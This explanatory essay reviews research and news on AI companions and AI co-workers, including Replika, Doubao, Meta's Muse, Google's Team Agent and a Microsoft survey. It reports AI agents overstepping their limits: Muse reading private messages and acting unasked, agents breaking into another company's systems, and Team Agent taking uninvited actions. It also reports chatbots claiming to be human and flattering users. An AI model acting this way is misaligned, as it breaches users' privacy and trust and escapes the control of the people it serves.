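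A Doubao user surnamed Chen built a character from her ex-boyfriend's personality and voice, and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She told Sixth Tone that the character had become an addiction and made it harder to move on. Yet when it disappeared, she joined a rights-protection group and paid for a replacement elsewhere, and she would pay to have the original back. Her case gives some support to both the government, whose rules were meant to prevent this kind of dependence, and its critics, because the sudden shutdown left her grieving and searching for another supplier.

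### Muse and Dots

The disputes of autumn 2026 were about agents that people chose to use and then found too forward. In September, Meta released Muse, an always-running personal agent. OpenAI announced a rival, Dots, three weeks later. In *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI*, Wright (2026) interpreted the Dots' cuddly, emoji-like faces as an attempt to repair OpenAI's reputation after its agents broke into another company's systems.

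Early users called Meta's AI agent Muse "creepy", according to ClawBeat's *Meta's New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released* (2026), a summary of a Futurism article. In one reported incident, Muse appeared to have read someone's private text messages through their device's notifications, and a Meta employee later tried to explain how this worked. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported that Meta employees had complained about Muse taking actions nobody had asked for. They worried that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data.

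Muse was nonetheless popular. It rose quickly in Apple's App Store, and Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. Not everyone who sets up an account keeps using it, but these figures make it hard to argue that most people found the idea repellent. Users had also complained about unwanted help from Clippy, though Clippy could not read their messages.

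### What the critics object to, and how users reply

Some objections would disappear if people could easily refuse the product. Many Snapchat reviewers, for instance, objected to My AI intruding on them, not to other people using it. A working delete button would largely have fixed this.

People who object to fakery want more than this, because even if they remove a machine that passes for a person from their own screens, it can still mislead others. In November 2026, Phillips reported in *The Ticker Tape* how companion chatbots answered when asked whether they were human. On Character.AI, a time traveller and an imitation of Oscar Wilde both said yes. A chatbot on another site, Nastia, described itself as "not quite human". Hardly anyone will believe they are talking to Oscar Wilde, and users of such sites want characters to stay in role. The same answer would be much more worrying from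 a character with an ordinary name and job.

People can fear that AI will replace human relationships even when they are told it is a machine. *AI Companion Apps Are a Dating Deal-Breaker for Many Singles* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 American singles in which a majority considered the use of such apps a red flag in someone they might date. Most accepted AI's help with tasks such as editing a dating profile. Mitchell gives no percentages for either finding. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, commissioned the survey. It sells the kind of AI features that respondents accepted, and would lose business if people chose AI partners instead of dates.

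The finding is still plausible, since most Americans rule out AI companionship for themselves. But objecting to a partner's AI girlfriend is different from rejecting AI company for oneself. The objection may come from jealousy, or from a guess about what sort of person uses one. Mitchell quotes a commenter who would feel sad for a Replika user but would stop dating them.

Users often say that this pity is part of the problem. One person in Lai's study insisted that the connection between humans and AI was "a bond that matters", not a flaw. Song Wenxin, a designer who was not very attached to AI herself, told the Associated Press that not everyone has enough support in real life. She had relied on AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, argues that people can recover from losing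 an AI companion only if others acknowledge their distress.

This is a strong argument against mocking people, because shame could make them hide the habit from friends who might help. It supports the products less strongly, because someone can deserve sympathy for losing a comfort that was also harming them, as Chen's account of her artificial ex-boyfriend illustrates.

Both kinds of protester distrust the companies' motives, though people who love a chatbot may be angrier with its maker than people who have never used one. The people who defaced Friend's posters thought Schiffmann was making money from loneliness. Replika's users thought Luka had used sex to sell them subscriptions and then abandoned them. One #keep4o user told people not to hate GPT-5, because OpenAI's greed wasn't the model's fault.

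### Age limits and companion laws

Governments and companies have acted mostly on the objection about children. When My AI appeared, critics who posed as young teenagers got it to give advice on hiding the smell of alcohol and on meeting a much older man. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. In August 2025, a leaked document showed that Meta's rules had allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passage.

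In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November, first limiting them to two hours a day. It offered them interactive stories instead. According to its chief executive, minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so the ban cost the company far less than a similar one for adults would have. It also put teenagers attached to a character through the kind of loss that adult Replika users had protested against.

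New York's law on AI companions, the first of its kind in the United States, took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must have a procedure for recognising suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind users that the companion is not human, at the start and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's law followed on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations, so it can apply to general-purpose products as well as companion apps. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human. For users they know are minors, they must also take steps to prevent sexual content and give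 reminders every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's access because he thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors.

The crisis procedures could help someone who confides only in a chatbot. The reminders address the objection about fakery, but they are less likely to matter because many people who become attached to chatbots already know that the chatbots are artificial.

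Neither law deals with what happens when a company withdraws a companion. Lai suggests archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry part of a relationship over to a new model. Chen Yu similarly wants platforms to let people save memories and move their characters. These measures would have addressed many of the complaints about Replika, GPT-4o and Doubao. But they might prolong attachments that regulators are trying to discourage, and a company that thinks a model is unsafe has good reason not to keep it running.

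### Suleyman's case against AI that seems conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants companies to prevent some of these attachments by designing AI differently. In an August 2025 essay, he argued that developers would soon be able to combine fluent conversation, a long memory, an appealing personality, claims about its own experience, and goals of its own into an AI that seems conscious. He saw no evidence that existing AI was conscious, but he worried that many people would come to believe it was, and would campaign for its rights and welfare while neglecting those of humans and animals.

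Suleyman would leave out the features that create this impression. He thinks AI should not claim to have feelings or a wish to keep existing, and should sometimes remind people what it is. This goes further than the American laws, which require a notice but allow the features themselves.

In some #keep4o posts, people begged OpenAI not to "kill" the model and wrote of its soul, which looks like the start of what Suleyman feared. But most of the claims about rights in Lai's and Wu's studies were about what OpenAI owed its users. In the AIMS survey, the share of Americans who think an existing AI is sentient was no higher in 2026 than in 2021. Suleyman's forecast, however, was about more advanced systems. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm AI also made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI has feelings.

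Much of what makes a chatbot seem conscious also makes it pleasant to use, which is the harder problem for Suleyman. Memory and warmth were among the things people missed most when their companions changed. He does not want to remove them, and says Microsoft's goal is a supportive AI companion that never pretends to be a person. Two months after his essay, Microsoft gave its Copilot assistant an animated face called Mico, which smiled, changed colour and looked sad during sad conversations.

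## AI as a co-worker since 2023

In July 2024, Lattice, which sells software for managing staff, drew similar protests when it announced that it would create official employee records for AI systems. In *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment*, Franklin (2024), the company's chief executive, wrote that employers would train these "digital workers", set them goals, measure their performance and give each one a manager. A sample organisation chart listed a sales agent called Piper as an employee. Three days later, Franklin added a note saying that Lattice would not pursue the idea.

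According to HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024), many people on LinkedIn asked whether Lattice was equating software with human employees. In *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI ‘workers’*, Rogelberg (2024) reported that technology executives thought the plan disrespected the humanity of real employees. Rogelberg concluded that employees were not quite ready to work alongside AI, but executives can't speak for employees. The evidence from Lattice's CEO, Sarah Franklin, had the same weakness, because it came from human resources managers, over half of whom said they already planned to "hire" digital workers.

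The critics objected mostly to the status Lattice wanted to give the software. Piper was already on the market, and companies could still use it after Lattice dropped the records. A record naming the manager responsible for an AI system might even have eased Shneiderman's worry that calling software a teammate obscures who is accountable for it.

### Which tasks workers want to hand over

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks done on a computer. After a short recorded interview about their job, workers considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task completely, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

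For 46.1% of tasks, the average rating was above 3 ("moderately"), which the researchers count as a positive attitude. The average was 4 or higher for only 7.1% of tasks, and 2 or lower for 6.2%. These averages may hide some disagreement, because each task had only about eight raters. If four wanted AI to take over entirely and four did not want it at all, the average would be 3.

When people gave a task at least a 3, their most common reason (69.4%) was that automating it would free up time for more valuable work. They were somewhat less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation might threaten their job. Workers in arts, design and media were the most reluctant, with a positive average rating for only 17.1% of their tasks. Several of them welcomed help with tedious or administrative work but refused to let AI do the creative part.

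In the recorded interviews, 28.0% of workers expressed some worry or negative feeling about using AI in their daily work. Of these workers, 45.0% doubted that it was accurate or reliable, 23.0% feared for their jobs and 16.3% mentioned its lack of human qualities. The last group made up only about one in twenty of all the workers interviewed. More might have agreed if asked directly, but it was evidently not what most people thought of first.

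Shao and colleagues also report that workers in 47 of the 104 occupations mainly wanted an "equal partnership" with AI. The workers were asked how much collaboration a task would need to be done effectively, and the researchers interpreted "moderate collaboration needed" as equal partnership. That answer was also the middle of five options, which people often choose when they are unsure, so the result may not reflect a wish for AI teammates. Editor was the only occupation in which most tasks got the highest rating, meaning that human involvement was essential.

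When workers described the AI they would like, the most common idea (23.1%) was a system with a specific role or function, such as checking the quality of genetic sequencing data and flagging faulty samples. Almost as many (23.0%) described a supportive assistant, and 16.5% wanted AI to take over some part of their work completely. An assistant or a specialised checker could be part of a team without being a companion.

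Usage gave a very different impression of demand. The ten occupations that most wanted automation accounted for just 1.26% of conversations with Claude in the winter of 2024–25. That figure isn't adjusted for the number of people in those occupations, and workers there may not have had a suitable product. Even so, the heaviest users of workplace AI are not necessarily the people who most want its help.

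### A "cybernetic teammate" at Procter & Gamble

The best-known experiment on AI as a teammate took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports on 791 employees who spent a day developing product ideas for their own parts of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing how anyone had worked.

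The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI. The figures are in standard deviations.

| | Quality of proposal | Change in positive feelings during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and nearly 10% better than one person working without it. AI also supplied some of the expertise a colleague would have brought. Researchers working alone without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

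The experiment's closest evidence on whether people want an AI teammate is indirect and comes from participants' ratings of their enthusiasm, energy, excitement, anxiety, frustration and distress. Those who used AI reported stronger positive feelings and weaker negative ones, but they might have felt just as good about any tool that made a hard day's work easier. Participants were not asked whether the chatbot felt like a colleague. They had also signed up partly to learn about generative AI, so those who spent the day without it may have been disappointed.

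Having a human colleague still helped in some ways. Participants began by producing five ideas and choosing one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people who had AI. The researchers suggest that chatbots tend to affirm ideas that a colleague would question, though they note that participants may not have used AI to make the choice. Pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth about 15% of the time, compared with about 8% for individuals with AI. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061), but a company that cares mainly about its best ideas has some reason to keep people working together.

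The pairs were mostly strangers who met online for a day, so the experiment compared AI with a new acquaintance rather than a trusted colleague. Procter & Gamble had given money to Harvard Business School, which partly funded the research, and one of the researchers had been a paid consultant for the company.

### Performing well together

People with AI can outperform people without it and still do worse than the AI would have done alone. Suppose a radiologist correctly reads 80 scans out of 100, an AI system reads 90, and the two together read 86. The radiologist does better with the AI, but the hospital would get better results from the AI alone. Researchers call an improvement over the human alone "augmentation" and use "synergy" for cases where the combination beats both the human and the AI.

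*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The same group's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update that includes newer, generative systems, found the same pattern. In the update, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

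In the Procter & Gamble experiment, people with AI did better than people without it (augmentation). The experiment couldn't test whether they also did better than AI alone (synergy), because it had no AI-only group. Many participants took more than three-quarters of their final text from the chatbot, which might have scored as well without them. But their contribution may have been essential, for example in asking good questions and rejecting bad answers.

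Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist interviewed for *Can AI Make the Team?* in Communications of the ACM, says people sometimes rely on AI too much and sometimes too little. He thinks it has had too much influence on court sentencing, while doctors have sometimes discounted its conclusions too much. Either mistake could make a person and an AI perform worse together than the better of the two would alone. Etzioni also thinks it's a mistake to call AI a partner, because a human partner has feelings to consider, whereas with AI only the answers matter.

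None of these averages measure whether people want to work with AI. An editor may insist on staying involved even if the AI would do better alone, because the editor enjoys the work, needs the salary or is responsible for the result. Someone else may enjoy working with a chatbot that makes their decisions worse, and a company that measures only output could miss both preferences.

### A sociable agent in Google's teams

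The chatbot at Procter & Gamble replied only when someone typed to it. Google built an agent that could also post messages without being asked, and deployed it in more than 20 of its own teams over five months. The agent, which Qadri and colleagues call Team Agent, had its own account, so a team could add it to chats, documents and lists of software bugs as it would add a new colleague. People could ask it to summarise a discussion or schedule a meeting. It could also determine on its own that people needed a meeting, turn a conversation into a document, or suggest that two people continue their argument elsewhere.

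The AI's developers wanted people to treat it as a teammate, so they instructed it to be friendly and sociable. It joked, praised people's work, reacted to messages with emojis and sent private messages about how people were communicating. This was much more social presence than it needed to file bugs.

In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. They chose people with both positive and negative views, so the interviews can show why people disagreed but not how common each view was among users. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers, and four had used the agent for only a week. The company's developers were among the paper's authors, but the interviewers had not worked on the agent and did not share the raw interview data with those who had.

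Users appreciated much of Team Agent's routine work. One called it a "lifesaver". Another user's design document was lost in the team's chat for a month, until a senior colleague asked Team Agent for a good example, saw the document and approved it.

The agent's friendliness, including its jokes and emojis, made some users trust it more and others trust it less. One person said, "I never imagined it was going to try to be my friend." Another thought that companion-like behaviour was bad for society and wanted an impersonal tool. One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns, and a member of that team trusted it more for having a personality. A user in another team thought personality helped people feel more connected.

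Some objections to Team Agent's emojis were practical and would have applied however charming the agent was. In a work chat, a thumbs-up often means someone has seen a problem or is dealing with it. When the agent added its own reactions, people had to work out whether they meant anything. One user said colleagues ignored requests for help because they saw activity under the message and assumed someone was handling it, when it was only the agent.

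Praise also bothered people for more than one reason. Some attributed it to language models' tendency to flatter and did not take it as real appreciation. One never wanted software to be excited for them. Another pointed out that even a human personal assistant would not send emojis to keep up the boss's self-esteem. The developers had wanted the AI to act like a colleague, but for this user its manner was more familiar than a real colleague's would be.

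### Corrections from a machine

Team Agent's private messages about people's tone caused some of the strongest reactions. It took a sarcastic joke seriously and messaged the person who made it, objecting to the language and mood. A member of that team was "freaked" out. Another user felt pressure to always be positive in case the agent complained. Some people moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent, and one suspected that their team was using its main chat less.

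Qadri and colleagues note that Team Agent collected and stored data in much the same way as the email and chat systems these employees already used. Unlike those systems, the agent took part in conversations and commented on people's jokes, which reminded them that software was reading their messages.

Some people welcomed an agent that spoke up. When an engineering lead told the agent in front of the whole team to stop talking, it replied privately that it would have preferred to hear this in private. The lead was impressed and shared the reply, and a colleague concluded, "It has a feeling." A manager said it could be useful for an agent to point out the manager's own bad behaviour when nobody else dared to. One user wanted an agent that would challenge people as a good project manager does, and another was glad when the agent warned them that their work had drifted from the team's plan.

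People seem to have been more comfortable with corrections to their work than with judgements of their character or manners. This may be because anyone can check a warning about a project against the plan, but judging whether a joke went too far requires knowing the people involved. However, there are only a few examples of each, and the colleague who was impressed by the agent's complaint to the engineering lead thought such feedback could improve the team.

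Several people disliked the idea of a machine having authority over them. One said it made others feel "babysat". Another said feedback was "a manager thing" and should never come from an agent. A third welcomed career advice from senior people but would strongly dislike it from software. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024), whose article Qadri and colleagues cite, found that people felt less autonomy and resisted more when an algorithm monitored them than when a human did.

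Team Agent only gave nudges and advice, though, and colleagues could ignore or mute it. Working under an AI that sets people's hours or pay would be a much bigger change, and these users' annoyance at being nudged is weak evidence of how people would respond to it. Their views on whether AI should direct people were more definite. One said that employees are paid to make decisions, so humans should keep setting the direction. The manager who welcomed criticism from an agent also wanted people to keep some responsibilities so that they could improve and advance in their careers.

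### Independence that has to be earned

From its first day, Team Agent could act without permission, and some of its early mistakes wasted people's time. It left many comments on one team's documents because it mistook successive drafts for contradictions, and several developers spent part of a morning dealing with the comments. It tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports. It also shared a link to someone's unfinished poster after seeing a colleague ask how it was going.

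All of these actions might have helped in slightly different circumstances. A person on the team would probably have known that the vice-president doesn't fix bugs and that "I can't wait to show you" means "not yet". Team Agent had access to the files but not to this kind of knowledge, much of which nobody had written down.

Users compared this with how they treat new employees, who usually start with easy tasks and get more freedom after doing them well. One user said of the agent, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space", and added that they might accept more independence if it had earned it. Another team had taken that approach by limiting the agent to low-risk tasks in its own chat, where members could correct its mistakes before anyone else saw them.

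The users noticed a weakness in the comparison with a new employee. If a person is excellent at finding faults in complicated software, we can usually trust them not to interrupt a meeting because they misunderstood a joke. Team Agent could be very good at finding faults and very bad at judging when to interrupt. A good record on one kind of task may therefore be a poor reason to give an agent freedom on another. Teams would be safer extending its independence one task at a time.

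Teams also need to know whether the agent has learned from its mistakes. One user told an agent to respond less often and it agreed, but the user couldn't see where it had recorded the instruction or whether it would keep following it. Johnson and Vera's requirements of observability, predictability and directability, set out before such agents existed, cover most of what was missing.

How the agent was introduced affected people's patience with it. Those who saw it as their team's own experiment forgave its faults, and one compared it to a puppy that was fun but not yet trustworthy. Another person felt it had been "thrust upon us" and disliked nearly everything it did uninvited. Every team member had signed a consent form, and teams could choose who received private messages, but at least one user didn't remember agreeing to be messaged. Formal consent evidently did not always make people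 feel they had a choice.

### What Microsoft's workers want from people and from AI

Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, asked many more people about many more qualities. They first interviewed 22 Microsoft employees about great colleagues and great AI tools, and used the answers to list 75 qualities covering ability, cooperation, integrity and benevolence (caring about people). They worded each quality as something observable, such as "acts with your interests at heart", so that respondents could rate software without first deciding whether it has feelings.

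In July and August 2026, 732 employees rated qualities in a human co-worker, and 802 others rated the same qualities in an AI, on a scale from "detrimental to have" to "essential to have". To keep the survey short, each person rated only 31 to 44 qualities, so each quality received roughly 350 to 450 ratings for humans and as many for AI. Because different people rated humans and AI, respondents could not adjust one set of answers to fit the other. But the results compare the two groups' average priorities, and don't show how any one person would divide work between a colleague and a machine.

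Respondents wanted much the same basics from humans and AI, including sound judgement, honesty and thorough work. There was no meaningful difference for 38 of the 75 qualities. Of the rest, 18 were wanted more from humans and 19 were wanted more from AI.

The researchers called a quality "contested" if they could be fairly confident that more than 10% of raters considered it unimportant or harmful in an AI. Seventeen met this test:

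| Type of quality | Contested for AI |
|---|---|
| Warmth and recognition (10) | Empathy, caring, social skill, social sensitivity, friendliness, managing emotions, building confidence, sharing credit, taking interpersonal risks, taking equal turns in conversation |
| Cooperation (6) | Proactivity, facilitation, managing conflict, building consensus, finding agreements that suit everyone, humility |
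| Ability (1) | Taking genuine ownership |

Even the lowest-rated of all 75 qualities was very important or essential in an AI to 38% of those who rated it, so "contested" does not mean that most people rejected these qualities. People also gave warmth a fairly low priority in human colleagues, and they wanted only modestly less of it from AI. The 15 qualities most concerned with caring for people and connecting them averaged 3.58 out of 5 for AI and 3.89 for humans.

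Some people who valued warmth in an AI liked being able to work without feeling judged, which is also a large part of the appeal of confiding in a chatbot. Others thought artificial care was insincere, or worried that it would blur the difference between real compassion and a substitute. People disliked encouragement that seemed undeserved. One respondent did not want "an echo chamber" that would give them false confidence in an idea.

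People can see AI as a colleague without wanting it to be a friend. On average, respondents said that working with AI had felt between "somewhat" and "quite a bit" like working with a co-worker (3.6 out of 5). When they divided 100 points between being good at the work and treating people well, they gave 73 to being good at the work for an AI co-worker, compared with 54 for a human one. Those who felt more strongly that AI was like a co-worker wanted somewhat more warmth from it. The survey can't show whether seeing AI as a co-worker made people want more warmth from it, or whether people who wanted a warmer AI were more likely to see it as a co-worker.

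The six contested qualities in cooperation mostly involve influencing other people. One respondent thought AI should not mediate between two parties because neither should trust it to have their interests at heart. Respondents welcomed proactive AI until it did something nobody had authorised. One had to do "damage control" after an AI took an action they had never intended to take. Team Agent's users had made much the same complaint, but about the particular agent they had worked with.

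### Ownership for people, transparency for AI

Respondents wanted people to take ownership of results, and many thought it made no sense to ask this of an AI. In 59% of the comments explaining low ratings of AI for ownership and similar qualities, respondents said that accountability had to stay with humans. If an AI's report misleads a customer, for example, someone at the company has to apologise, pay for the damage and make sure it doesn't happen again. One interviewee said the worst outcome would be an AI making decisions that they should have made and leaving them to deal with the consequences.

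Holding a person accountable for an AI's decisions is fair only if that person has enough control over the work. An employee who has to approve hundreds of these decisions a day without time to check them may just end up taking the blame for mistakes they had no chance to catch.

Respondents wanted AI to be more transparent than a human colleague, partly because they have to answer for its work. They wanted 7 of the 11 qualities related to transparency and principle more from AI than from humans. These included showing where information came from, flagging uncertainty and making its actions visible. Nearly 72% of the comments explaining high ratings for an AI's integrity were about being able to judge its output and catch errors.

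People who have worked together for a few years usually know whose figures they need to check, and they can ask a colleague how they reached a conclusion. An AI's fluent answer gives them much less to judge it by. One interviewee complained that AI was "confidently wrong all the time", and that people aren't necessarily like that.

Respondents also wanted AI to disagree with them when they were wrong. One wrote, "I don't need a lap dog or yes man!" But they may like disagreement less when they get it. Choudhuri and colleagues cite research in which making people think before relying on AI reduced overreliance but also made them like the tool less. A company that judges its assistant by user ratings could easily end up removing the behaviour its customers say they want.

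Microsoft and Google make AI for workplaces, and their employees are unusually familiar with it. More than two-thirds of the Microsoft respondents who rated AI used it several times a day. Employees like these are probably more open to AI colleagues than most workers, and their reservations are unlikely to come from inexperience. But Microsoft invited 20,000 employees and only about one in ten responded, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so.

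Their jobs may matter even more. Microsoft staff in sales, consulting and customer service gave an AI that connects with and cares for people a higher priority than software engineers did, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale. Teachers or nurses might also want more warmth from AI, or they might want to keep that part of the job for themselves. Shao and colleagues surveyed many more occupations and found clear differences between them, but they asked about handing tasks over to AI, not about its personality.

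### When a colleague uses AI

Most office workers also encounter AI through the work that colleagues send them. Choudhuri and colleagues asked what counts as good and bad practice when this happens, and were able to classify answers from 991 people. Of these, 63.6% said that the sender should read and check the work first. Almost a fifth complained that colleagues saved themselves time by leaving others to find the mistakes or shorten the work. One person described a colleague who had AI summarise a document and then asked the document's author whether the summary was correct.

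These complaints could make AI unpopular even with people who like their own assistant. A sender who uses AI to draft quickly can leave the recipient with nine pages to check. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it could also make unchecked work look more polished and so harder to distrust. Some recipients didn't find it helpful when the sender added a label asking them to verify the content, because they still had to do the checking that the sender had skipped.

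About 12% wanted colleagues to disclose that they had used AI, but 5% thought AI use needed no special disclosure or that the real lapse was failing to use it. Some said their employers expected or rewarded AI use. If a company tells everyone to use AI, a colleague's use of it is weak evidence that they like it.

A smaller group (5.9%) objected to using AI to write personal messages or to profile and rank colleagues without their knowledge. One said that a retirement note is partly meant to show the sender's attention, so having AI write it could suggest that the recipient wasn't worth the effort. Another imagined one AI writing a message and another replying, without the two colleagues having said anything to each other.
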